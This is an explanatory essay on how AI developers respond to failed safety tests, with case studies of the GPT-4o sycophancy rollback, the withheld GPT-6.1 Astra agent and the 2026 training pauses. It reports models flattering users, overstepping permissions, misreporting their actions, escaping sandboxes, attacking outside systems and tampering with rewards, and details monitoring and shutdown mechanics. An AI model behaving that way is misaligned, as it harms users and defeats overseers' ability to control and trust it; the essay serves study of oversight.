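# Graded responses to failed safety tests in AI deployment change control

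## Changes, safety tests and the possible responses to a failure

Change control is the set of rules an organisation follows to propose, test, approve and release changes to a system, and to reverse them if necessary. Laboratories and medical device makers have long worked under such rules. AI developers also have to manage changes, but at a faster pace, since a chatbot may change every few weeks. Any change can make it more dangerous as well as more useful.

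The released version is the one now in use, and a candidate is a changed version under test that the public does not yet have. Before the test, the developer writes down one or more acceptance criteria, the results that the candidate must reach to be released, such as at most 1 harmful answer to 500 test prompts. The developer sets the criteria first because a team that has already seen the score can easily decide that it was good enough. If the candidate meets the criteria, an authorized person approves it and the developer releases it, often to a small share of users at first. The developer then monitors the new version by reading complaints and logs and repeating some tests, looking for faults that the earlier tests missed.

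Eventually a candidate will fail a safety test, or monitoring will find a fault in the released version. Under a strict rule, the developer responds to any failure by rejecting the candidate or going back to the previous version. A graded rule assigns responses of different strength to different test results. The strict rule is simple and hard to argue around, but it also rejects some good versions, since a sound system can fail a test by chance. A graded rule can spare those versions, but it also makes it easier for people under commercial pressure to pick the mildest response. Whether it can keep the protection of a strict rule depends largely on how precisely the developer specifies which results trigger which responses.

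### What can change

A chatbot consists of a model and the components around it. The model's weights are the numbers, often many billions, that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns an input into an answer. The surrounding components include a system prompt (standing instructions that the developer places before every conversation), filters that check inputs and outputs, and tools such as a web browser. Permissions set who may use the system, how much they may use it, and what the system may do without asking for approval.

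Any one of these can cause a safety failure even when the others stay the same. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes a hypothetical company that raises the number of prompts a customer may send per hour without changing the model's weights. The old limit had forced autonomous agents built on the model to stop several minutes into each hour. Under the higher limit, people use such agents to try to steal trade secrets and destabilise a small country's government.

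The effects of changing a model's weights are the hardest to confine. A change to ordinary code alters particular lines, and an engineer can look up which other parts of the program depend on those lines and test them, though this is harder when the code is badly tangled. Weights can't be traced this way, because nearly every answer draws on a large share of the same numbers, and further training changes many of them at once, in whatever direction improves the score on the training examples. A round of training meant to make refusals less preachy may also change how the model talks about medicines, and nobody can rule this out by comparing the old and new weights. *Change Control for AI Systems in Regulated Labs*, a trade article by Bradley, calls any update to the weights "functionally a new model".

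Training can also fail to change a model as intended. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), a review of the research, describes how training on human approval can teach models to flatter their users. It also covers "unlearning", a family of methods for removing a dangerous capability from a trained model. These methods suppress the capability in most situations, but a determined user can often restore it with the right prompts or some further training.

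A system prompt also acts on every answer, so its effects can spread too, but a developer can read it and remove one sentence while keeping the rest. A developer who has kept the old weights can restore the old model completely, but has no reliable way to remove one unwanted effect of training and keep the others.

### Five responses, from mild to severe

A narrow correction targets one fault and leaves the rest of the system in place. It may be a new line in the system prompt, a filter, or a small amount of further training. Prompt changes and filters can go live the same day, but training takes longer. The developer then has to repeat the failed prompts and try fresh variants of them, since repeating them alone shows only whether those exact prompts are fixed. It also has to run a sample of ordinary requests, in case the correction blocks harmless ones. If the correction changed the model's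 weights, there is a good case for rerunning the whole safety suite.

Restriction leaves the version in use, but with fewer users, functions or permissions. The developer can block certain accounts, cap the number of prompts, switch off a tool or forbid high-stakes uses. These limits take effect almost at once if the developer has built the controls in advance. The developer needs to test whether users can get around the restriction, and whether customers who depended on the missing function can manage without it. The fault remains for anyone who still has access to the affected part.

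Rollback replaces the released version with an earlier one. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, reports that it can do this worldwide within 12 hours and has tested the procedure. OpenAI says it can also roll back globally and did so with an update to its GPT-4o model. Both claims come from the companies' own survey answers, published in *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety. The earlier version still needs retesting, even though it has already passed its tests, because it may have passed before the latest attacks were known, and the tools and prompts around it have since changed. A rollback also discards any good changes released with the bad one.

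Retraining repeats a substantial part of training to produce a new candidate, which the developer must test from the beginning. It is the slowest response. O'Brien and his co-authors say that developing a base model takes months. Some faults leave the developer little choice but to retrain. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists retraining and revoking the model's files among the things that distinguish language model incidents from conventional software incidents. Retraining protects nobody while it is under way, so a developer with a dangerous version in use has to combine it with a faster response.

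Withdrawal takes a version out of service without replacing it. For a candidate, it means withholding the release. Switching a model off is quick, but applications built on it stop working, which could cause deaths in some industries. O'Brien and colleagues therefore want safety-critical customers to have a fallback ready. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta pulled its language model Galactica after three days. Few customers can have come to depend on either in that time, and O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will be slower to pull models with many applications built on them. They ask for "an extremely high bar" for returning a model to service once it has proved capable of catastrophic failure, with outside auditors involved if possible.

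A stronger response can be faster to carry out than a milder one. A developer may be able to roll back in hours, while the narrow correction it would prefer takes a week of training and testing. It can then roll back first and switch to the correction once that is ready.

### An early framework, and what it left open

*Deployment corrections* was an early attempt to set out such a range for frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose ones. Its authors found very little public work on what a developer should do once a model in use fails an evaluation. They borrowed a four-stage process from cybersecurity: preparation, monitoring, execution, and recovery. Their corrections fall into five groups:

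- restrictions on particular users
- limits on how often people may use the model
- restrictions on capabilities or features, including output filters and further training to remove a capability
- restrictions on use cases
- shutdown

The list mainly covers access, so it does not match the five responses above one for one. The paper's table has no row for rollback, which the paper mentions elsewhere as a fallback for customers. The framework also assumes that the developer controls access, but a company cannot recall a model's weights once it has published them.

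O'Brien and colleagues have already suggested graded triggers as a remedy for false alarms, with a low threshold for gentle responses such as output filtering and a high one for shutdown. If a single threshold sets off a drastic response, frequent false alarms will mean that the company withdraws the model needlessly or that staff learn to ignore alerts. In the example O'Brien and colleagues describe in some detail, the company has demonstrable evidence that someone is using the model to design a dangerous new pathogen. It calls an emergency meeting and decides to keep the model available only to approved safety-critical users. Everyone else goes back to the previous generation of model until the company has dealt with the problem.

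The paper recommends automatic responses where people would be too slow and manual ones where no preset threshold covers the problem. One of its invented scenarios uses both. One night, a model starts giving answers unrelated to users' questions. When users mark more than 3% of answers as unsatisfactory, an automatic limit cuts off all but a few essential customers. By 5 a.m. the security team has concluded that someone is tampering with customers' requests. The chief executive is asleep, and the team lead, following a written playbook, shuts the model down without further authorisation because the cause is unknown. The model itself turns out to have been hijacking requests to obtain more computing power, and the company refuses to restore any earlier model until it has checked that model for the same behaviour.

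The scenario is more specific than the framework around it. The authors use the 3% as an illustration without deriving it, and they leave the division of authority out of scope. They close with a list of open questions, including who should share the power to start a correction, which triggers should alert a person and which should act automatically, and what a developer must establish before a model returns.

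Later work has only partly answered these questions. By December 2025 twelve companies had published safety policies for their frontier models, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, which evaluates such models. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds that some developers use their thresholds as tripwires, with an outcome such as "do not release", while others use them as ladders on which each step calls for specified safeguards. There is less to report on authority. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, published in July 2026, says that company frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds and clear decision authority, and that it remains unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the executives. Z.ai says that it has a threshold for emergency response and a named incident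 commander, but its published answer does not give the threshold. O'Brien was still asking about escalation in 2026, when *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, written with Covino and Mittelsteadt, urged the US Congress to find out what internal protocols, if any, govern when AI companies must escalate incidents to their leadership.

Automation has gone further at a smaller scale. *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) describes a system that detects incidents while an AI agent is working, guides the agent through containment and recovery, and then writes a rule to block similar incidents. The paper reports success rates above 90% for each of these steps on three types of agent. The system acts on one agent's task, so I would not treat these rates as evidence about deciding to roll back a model that millions of people use.

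### Failures before release and failures in use

When a candidate fails, the developer can keep the released version in use and look for the cause without hurry. The developer loses time and whatever improvement the candidate would have brought. But if the candidate was meant to fix a fault in the released version, holding it back leaves that fault in place.

A fault in a deployed system does harm while the developer investigates. O'Brien and colleagues therefore separate containment, which limits the damage now, from remediation, which removes the cause and may take much longer. Restriction and rollback are mostly containment.

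The two situations can overlap. Developers often run their newest models inside the company before public release, and a candidate that staff use for daily work can do harm during that time. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that outsiders know far less about how companies decide on this internal use.

### An invented example: 3 harmful answers in 500

Suppose a company tests a chatbot update on 500 prompts, having decided beforehand to accept at most 1 harmful answer, and the update gives 3. The measured rate is 0.6%, but with so few failures the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1% to 1.7%. The update has failed, but the company needs more than this number to decide what to do next. That decision depends mostly on four further questions, which are meant to help readers compare cases and are not a standard.

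An acceptance criterion has to name kinds of harm as well as count failures, because failures with the same score can differ in severity. The 3 answers might be crude jokes about a nationality, or they might be advice on lethal doses to a user who has just written that he wants to die. In the second case, even one such answer is too many, and better performance elsewhere does not make up for it.

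The response depends partly on whether the company knows the cause and whether the cause is confined to one part of the system. If all 3 answers came from a new search tool whose results bypass the filter, engineers can confirm this by switching the tool on and off and seeing the failure appear and disappear. They can then extend the filter, repeat the tests and have some confidence in the outcome. If the answers concern a medicine, a debt and a quarrel with a neighbour, and nothing connects them, filtering those topics would not remove the cause. Knowing the cause is not enough if it affects the whole system. For example, the company may know that its last round of training rewarded agreeable answers, and that this affects everything the model writes.

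If the version is not yet in use, the company can withhold it and take its time correcting it. If it is in use and users send 100,000 prompts of this kind a day, a rate of 0.6% means 600 harmful answers a day, or 4,200 if the company spends a week refining the correction.

A rollback requires an acceptable earlier version, so the company should run the same 500 prompts on the previous version before relying on it. If the test is new, the previous version may give 4 harmful answers, and a rollback would achieve nothing. Even if it passes, it may lack the update's fix for a data leak.

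Some combinations are easy to handle. If the harm is mild, the cause is confined and the system has no users yet, the company makes a narrow correction, tests again and releases. If the harm is severe, the cause is unknown and a sound earlier version exists, the company rolls back to that version first and then investigates. If no earlier version is acceptable, it must either restrict the system tightly enough to stop the harm or withdraw it, and then retrain the model.

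Choosing a response is difficult when the harm is severe, the version is already in use and the cause appears to be confined. A narrow correction may well be right, but it relies on a hurried judgement that the cause is confined, made by people who have every reason to want that to be true. If they roll back the version while they test that judgement, users go without the new features for some days. If they leave it in use and are wrong, users keep receiving the harmful answers while the company believes that it has dealt with them.

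## GPT-4o in April 2025: a prompt fix, then a full rollback

In April 2025 OpenAI had to choose between a quick repair and a rollback for a faulty update to GPT-4o that was already in use. GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT, which some 500 million people used each week. The updated model was sycophantic, flattering people and agreeing with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a post-mortem published a week after the release, says the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged people towards impulsive actions. One user wrote on Reddit that ChatGPT had supported a decision to stop taking a medicine, according to Infobae's Spanish-language news report *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos* (2026).

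### From Thursday to Tuesday

OpenAI expected the update to be minor. It began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. The *Model Release Notes* entry for that Friday lists better problem-solving and "subtle changes" to how the model responds, but does not mention that OpenAI had started training the model on users' ratings.

Over the weekend, staff watched early usage and read users' comments, and by Sunday they could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly, and on Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults. Free users got the earlier version first, and paying users got it later on Tuesday, as The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints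 about tone* (2025) describes.

The prompt change was probably a stopgap from the start. In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, New York Times reporters Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) found that the company had already decided by Sunday to abandon the update, so the new prompt covered the day or two that the rollback needed. OpenAI says the prompt removed much of the negative impact but gives no measurement. Staff looked at the evidence and made a judgement, and OpenAI's account mentions no preset threshold, such as a number of complaints, that would have triggered the prompt change or the rollback.

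### Which checks could stop the update

OpenAI put each candidate through several checks before launch. They differed a good deal in what they could do to a release.

| Check | What it covered | Power over the launch | Result in April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed sets of prompts on maths, coding, chat and personality | No stated power to block | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus questions on topics such as suicide and health | Could block | No block |
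| Hallucination and deception evaluations | Invented facts and misleading answers | Mostly tracked progress | Not published |
| Expert spot checks | Staff impressions from using the model | No defined consequence | Some testers felt it was "slightly off" |
| Small A/B tests | Ratings, preferences and usage among a few users | Weighed in the final decision | Positive |

OpenAI describes only its safety evaluations as blocking, and these mostly tested for deliberate misuse. A sycophantic model can harm people who ask for advice in good faith, but OpenAI had no deployment evaluation for sycophancy. Its researchers were studying emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process. Former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler pointed out to Fortune (2025) that the company's Model Spec, its public document on how its models should behave, has a section against sycophancy.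 A test was feasible, since OpenAI's rival Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

An A/B test gives some users the new version and others the old one, and compares how they respond. Here it was close to useless as a safeguard, because OpenAI had trained the update partly on thumbs-up ratings and then judged it partly by thumbs-up ratings. A model that has learned to please people will tend to do well on a measure of whether they are pleased. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the winning candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

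Accounts conflict on how clearly the testers had warned. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, though some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users, and three employees told them that this team opened an internal chat channel to discuss sycophancy. If the employees are right, managers overrode a specific warning, which would have been much easier to act on. Staff could have written a few hundred prompts that invite flattery and compared HH with the released version within days. On either account, OpenAI had not defined what should happen when testers had doubts. It weighed those doubts against the good numbers and launched the update.

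### Why the cause was hard to confine

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Each update combines many small adjustments that the company has tested separately. The April update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

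Testing changes separately can miss their combined effect. Suppose the primary signal takes 5 points off a flattering answer and each of three changes adds 2. With any one change, the answer scores −3, so training still discourages flattery. With all three, it scores +1, so training starts to favour it.

The suspected causes also lay in different parts of the system. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI attributed the sycophancy to putting too much weight on short-term feedback. Three days later, it added that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations made the problem worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes Aidan McLaughlin, who designs models at OpenAI, as saying that the update had also launched with a system message that had unintended effects.

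This makes a narrow correction hard to choose, since engineers cannot remove the effect of one reward signal from finished weights. To learn which of three changes, or which combination of them, was responsible, they might have to train and compare as many as eight versions. A new prompt requires no such diagnosis, but it leaves the trained tendency in place. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) later said that system prompts have "a more limited impact" on answers than changes to this later stage of training. An instruction against flattery might remove the lavish praise that people were mocking but leave the model just as ready to endorse an angry or impulsive decision.

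A rollback removes every suspect change at once, without requiring a diagnosis. That is a strong reason to prefer it when a fault may have several causes, provided the earlier version is sound.

A less serious fault shows that even a single known cause can be hard to confine. Some later OpenAI models kept mentioning goblins. The company traced this to one reward signal, used for a "Nerdy" personality that customers could select, but the habit had spread beyond that personality, according to Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us*. OpenAI removed the signal and filtered the training data. By then it had begun training its next model, GPT-5.5, and employees noticed the goblins as soon as they tested it. The company added an instruction to the prompt for its coding product, according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*. A prompt was a reasonable fix there because it does no harm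 if the model still mentions goblins occasionally.

### The version that OpenAI restored

OpenAI went back to a late-March version, known internally as GG, which was also sycophantic. Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025) reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had written before the rollback that "the last couple of" updates had this fault. GG was one of those updates. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found that OpenAI did not go back further because it wanted to keep GG's gains in maths, science and coding.

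The rollback therefore contained the problem, but fixing the underlying fault required a newly trained model. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, after using a sycophancy score as a reward in its training. On a fixed set of test messages, the most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy and GPT-5's main chat model scored 0.052, where lower is better. In early A/B tests, GPT-5 gave sycophantic answers 69% less often to free users and 75% less often to paying users. Outside evidence matters here because training against one score may inflate a model's results on similar scores. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports that a study involving researchers from the City University of New York and King's College London found a later model, GPT-5.2, substantially safer than GPT-4o. OpenAI's published comparison has no score for HH, the withdrawn update,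 so outsiders can't tell how much of the problem the rollback removed.

OpenAI tried to retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT when GPT-5 came out, but users protested and the company soon restored it for paying subscribers. It stayed until February 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* cites a Wall Street Journal report that officials had found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain, although OpenAI's official reason for retiring it was declining traffic. At least 13 lawsuits allege harm from GPT-4o, which people used for many months. HH was available for less than a week of that time.

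### Blocking a launch on testers' impressions

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let volunteers try a version before launch in some cases. It also promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible grounds for blocking a launch. It said it would block launches based on proxy measurements or qualitative signals, such as testers' impressions, even when A/B tests looked good.

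There is a good case for this rule, because experienced testers may notice faults that nobody thought to write a numerical test for. Delay before release also does fairly little harm. In April, a week's hold would have postponed some improvements but spared hundreds of millions of people a model that OpenAI had to withdraw anyway.

But testers will raise false alarms. OpenAI did not say how often its testers had disliked earlier updates that turned out well, so outsiders cannot judge how reliable their impressions are. People who know the old version well may find any change of tone wrong. Many users complained that GPT-5 was cold, for example, although outside experts found it safer than GPT-4o. A team that blocked launches based only on testers' impressions might have blocked the safer model.

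The number of complaints needed to block a launch strongly affects how many good candidates a company blocks and how many sycophantic ones it catches. Suppose ten testers try each candidate, and each tester has a 5% chance of disliking a good one and a 40% chance of noticing when one is sycophantic. If one complaint is enough to block a launch, the company will block about 40% of its good candidates and over 99% of the sycophantic ones. If it takes three, the company will block about 1% of the good candidates and 83% of the sycophantic ones. These invented figures assume that testers judge independently, so they would have to record their views before discussing the model with each other.

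A graded trigger could avoid part of this trade-off. One complaint would pause the launch for a few days while staff wrote a test for the suspected fault, and a bad result or several independent complaints would block it. The pause would need a rule about who can end it, or a manager with a launch date could end it within hours. OpenAI did not specify in its promise how strong a qualitative signal must be or who decides.

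### What OpenAI has reported since

OpenAI's testing has grown. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* compares the October 2025 update of ChatGPT's default model with the August version on new evaluation sets, including one for emotional reliance. By August 2026, OpenAI was publishing a system card, its report on a model's safety tests, even for an incremental update (*GPT-5.6 — August Updates*, 2026). It has been less consistent in keeping its promise to explain known limitations whenever it announces an incremental update. The release notes give some limitations for a voice update in June 2025 but none for the changes of tone in February and March 2026.

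Despite more testing, OpenAI had another rollback in June 2025, when it withdrew a version of its o4-mini model less than a week after deployment because automated monitoring had detected an increase in flagged content. The update was intended to improve the length of answers. This time OpenAI had a measured signal, though it did not publish the level that triggered the response.

OpenAI has not always blocked models that regressed on safety tests. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) reports that the company withheld that model in September 2026 because it had regressed on honesty about its actions and on asking permission. But OpenAI released GPT-5 even though its main chat model did significantly worse than GPT-4o on threatening hate speech and sexually exploitative content. OpenAI's researchers read the sexual outputs and judged them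 low severity, and the company promised improvements in both categories. None of these accounts describes OpenAI blocking a launch on testers' impressions alone, but such a case could easily stay private because the public never sees most rejected candidates.

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model behind free ChatGPT, to give shorter and less flattering answers. This update is the most direct test of the promise so far. Infobae reports that the new version made more factual errors than the 7 October version on all six of OpenAI's measures. Its score on the company's mental-health test fell from 51.73 to 48.68 (standard error about 0.97). If the older score had a similar standard error, the fall is roughly 2.2 times the standard error of the difference, which is more than chance would usually produce.

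OpenAI released the new version anyway, although after the GPT-4o rollback the company had listed hallucination as a possible blocking concern. The new version still made fewer factual errors than the model free users had in August, so it would pass a rule that required only fewer errors than in August but fail one that allowed no increase over the version it replaced.

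## GPT-6.1 Astra and the training pauses of 2026

A month before it released that Luna update, OpenAI withheld a more powerful model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it had got worse in two respects. The company had planned to launch Astra in October 2026 as an agent, a model that carries out long tasks with tools such as a browser or a code editor. It cancelled the launch in late September. By then it had also stopped training its most capable models because one of them had got past its network restrictions. OpenAI calls these separate cases, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted*, and The Korea Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* reports that the September incident involved a different model. OpenAI cancelled Astra because a candidate had failed its tests, but it stopped training because the process that produces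 candidates had become unsafe.

### Two failed evaluations

Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in two evaluations. The first tested whether the model does only what the user has authorised. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model sometimes carried on without asking permission and could turn to outside tools or services even when this was unsafe. The second tested whether the model truthfully reports what it has done, and it sometimes misled users about the steps it had taken. The two faults are worse together because a user who gets a false report is unlikely to notice that the agent went too far.

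The candidate was an improvement in other ways. It wrote better, managed complex jobs with less help and showed less "laziness," OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete.

OpenAI does not appear to have published a numerical criterion or the model's scores. LBC's *OpenAI scraps rollout of latest model amid safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli, a complexity scientist at City St George's, University of London, supported the decision and compared releasing the model to selling a car whose brakes sometimes fail. He also noted that outsiders cannot tell from the information released so far how likely this model was to cause harm.

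Without a number, outsiders can't tell which of two rules OpenAI applied. It may have required every version to reach a fixed safety floor, or it may have used a relative rule, which fails a candidate that is worse than its predecessor by more than some margin. Under a relative rule, GPT-6 Astra's safety record would have been hard to match. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test that gave models very hard hacking tasks and tempted them to attack the surrounding security systems instead. The older GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests and GPT-6 Astra in none. A successor that tried it once in 1,000 tests would fail a relative rule that allowed no loss, even though it would be far safer than GPT-5.6 Sol and would easily pass a floor that allowed 1 attempt in 100.

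The absence of observed failures may also make the older model look more reliable than it is. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. A candidate model can look worse than its predecessor partly because the earlier tests were easier or the earlier model recognised them as tests.

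### Staying in scope without giving up

Suppose a user asks an agent to total the expenses in 40 files, one of which is locked. A lazy agent adds up the other 39 and stops, while an agent that oversteps uses a colleague's saved password to open the last one. The user probably wants a total for the 39 files, a note that one is missing and a request for access. Training that penalises unfinished work discourages laziness, but it may encourage overstepping, because the model has to get past locked files as well as difficult sums to score well. A heavy penalty for overstepping can instead produce an agent that asks permission to open every file.

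Jain told the Wall Street Journal, in an interview that Digital Trends cites, that "for anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off." The company wants a model that respects its limits and still keeps working when a task gets hard.

The trade-off is probably not strict. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra was more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol and far more likely to stay within its scope, and it still solved some of the very hard tasks legitimately. But it was lazier than GPT-6.1 Astra, so part of its restraint may have come from giving up early. OpenAI has not published scores for laziness and scope violations on the same set of tasks, which would help settle this.

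OpenAI could have chosen a milder response by releasing GPT-6.1 Astra with tighter permissions and a more sensitive monitor. It already runs GPT-6 Astra with monitors that stop potentially unauthorised actions. In ChatGPT or Codex, its coding product, the user may then have to review the action before the agent continues. But OpenAI had written earlier that month that such safeguards cannot replace good alignment, its word for a model behaving as intended. Blocking an action also does not prevent a false report at the end of the task. Withholding the candidate had little effect on customers, who kept GPT-6 Astra and lost only the improvement.

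### The model that OpenAI kept

OpenAI dropped the release but kept the base model for further reinforcement learning. A base model is what comes out of the first and longest stage of training, on large amounts of text, before reinforcement learning shapes how the model acts. OpenAI is investigating what caused the regression and hopes to build later GPT-6 models on the same base. Reusing the base is much cheaper than starting again, and it makes sense if the fault arose during reinforcement learning.

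OpenAI had not established that when it cancelled the launch. *Path to Astra* credits GPT-6 Astra's good conduct partly to measures taken in the first stage of training, so the base model may matter too. Fazl Barez, who leads the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, raised a related doubt to the Science Media Centre. He said that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem does not necessarily remove the problem, and he wanted evidence that any improvement holds beyond those tests.

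Withholding a release also leaves open what staff may do with the model. Jain said that development must be safe inside the company too, but she reserved the phrase "extremely high bar" for models that OpenAI ships to users. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes an earlier case in which OpenAI restricted a model internally. A limited group of staff was using a model for very long tasks, and it failed in ways that the existing tests had not covered, so OpenAI paused access. The company then turned the failures into new tests, improved the model's training and added monitoring of whole tasks before restoring limited access.

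GPT-6.1 Astra had not reached that point by late autumn. On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) still named it as an example of "holding back models" when the company needs more time to meet its standards. That wording allows for a later release, whereas the September reports described the release as cancelled. OpenAI does not appear to have released a successor on the same base by early December.

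### Four pauses of different breadth

OpenAI and Anthropic also paused parts of their training between July and October 2026. OpenAI explained its summer pauses in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra*, and Anthropic explained its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Digital Trends reports the scope of OpenAI's September pause, and Mother Jones' *OpenAI cancels its advanced model launch, then heads to lunch with Trump* (2026) gives the conditions for resuming.

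| Pause | Trigger | What stopped | What continued | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, two weeks, announced 18 August | In July, agents in a security test broke out and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for deployment | Other research and product work | Hardened research systems and wider monitoring |
| OpenAI's largest planned run, held until 28 August | The same attack, and signs that GPT-6 Astra might be dangerously good at hacking | That run | Smaller training runs and evaluations | Tested safeguards and more evidence of aligned behaviour |
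| OpenAI, 11 days, to 1 October | A research model gained limited internet access | Training, evaluation and internal use with tools, for the most capable models | Less capable models and, it seems, customers' use | Systems able to contain the models, and live monitoring |
| Anthropic, several weeks in summer | Claude models got into real systems during outside security tests | Higher-risk training environments for unreleased models | Other reinforcement learning | A new detector; for some environments, manual review as well |

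### OpenAI in August

OpenAI's first response to the Hugging Face attack was broader than the two-week pause. It stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed the remaining work item by item and prioritized safety and alignment research in the move to the new, more secure systems. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI also deactivated an unreleased model that had played a key role in the attack.

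After this one incident, OpenAI withdrew one model for good, paused a class of training for two weeks and held its largest run for longer. Holding the largest run longer is sensible, because it would produce the most capable model, whose behavior the company would know least about. But OpenAI's post cites no earlier rule that set the two-week period or determined which runs to hold, so the company seems to have worked out these grades of response after the incident.

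OpenAI applied a written threshold to GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability. On 7 August, it said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the model had reached the "critical" level in the company's safety policy. It then extended live monitoring from training and evaluation to every use of the model with tools. OpenAI could take this step without first proving that the model was dangerous.

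OpenAI also introduced a rule with a fairly exact trigger. Automated monitors examine a model's activity and are meant to issue an alert within 30 minutes after suspicious activity comes to light. If they find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can prove within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Pausing when in doubt suits a training run, because a developer can usually restart it from a saved copy, so a false alarm wastes some hours of computing. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors.

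OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August after introducing new safety and security requirements, but kept some smaller experimental runs on hold. Its conditions for restarting were all matters of judgement. One of them, "more evidence of alignment", specified no test or score, so an outsider could not have told on 27 August whether OpenAI had met it.

### OpenAI in September

About three weeks later, a research model exploited a configuration error, gained limited internet access, and obtained answers from an outside chatbot. OpenAI's August controls were supposed to keep a single compromise from opening a way out. They evidently had a gap, so the August pause had not fully worked.

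Detection had become much faster. OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face attack about a week after it happened, whereas in September its monitors flagged the problem within 15 minutes, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). But the automatic shutdown failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours. If the alert had the highest priority, that was about five times the half hour the August rule gave staff. Developers need to rehearse the shutdown as well as test the detector, because a graded trigger gives no protection if its response does not start.

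The second pause was broader than the first. OpenAI stopped training all of its most capable models, and also stopped evaluating them and using them internally with tools. A broad pause is reasonable after a containment failure, since any model in the same systems could exploit the same gap. But it also makes containment harder to test, because the best way to find out whether a system can hold a strong model is to have one try to escape.

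In *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, OpenAI says it used its strongest models to attack the new boundaries before it resumed training. The agents found previously unknown flaws, and some escaped their isolated environments and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws, cut the training systems off from the internet and improved its shutdown procedure. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company concluded it had found no easy way for agents to get online without its monitors noticing. This does not rule out difficult routes or routes that the monitors would notice, and detecting an escape is reassuring only if the shutdown procedure now works.

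### Why Anthropic stopped less

Anthropic's incidents happened mostly in systems that outside testers had set up, and in three of them someone had left internet access open by mistake. The company stopped external hacking tests of unreleased models, briefly stopped its own, and resumed both under stricter rules. In training, it paused only the higher-risk environments. A training environment is a scored task on which the model practises and earns rewards, and one training run may use a great many. By 31 August most of this training had resumed. Some environments were still waiting for human review, and others for an improved version of the classifier that detects escape attempts.

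The narrow pause suits a containment problem that arose largely outside the company, but it is less suited to the models' behaviour. Anthropic also blames the models for possibly explaining away signs that the systems were real, and for being willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. Such tendencies carry over from one environment to another.

Anthropic suspects that defective environments help to cause these habits. To test this, it trained a model on 80 real environments in which models had cheated or could cheat. In simulations, the model tended to break out of its isolated environment, attack outside systems and tamper with its own rewards. Neither the same model before this training nor several public Claude models behaved as badly. The experiment is good evidence that such environments can cause severe misbehaviour. It is weaker evidence of how much harm a few of them do in an ordinary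 mix, because training on 80 of them is very heavy exposure.

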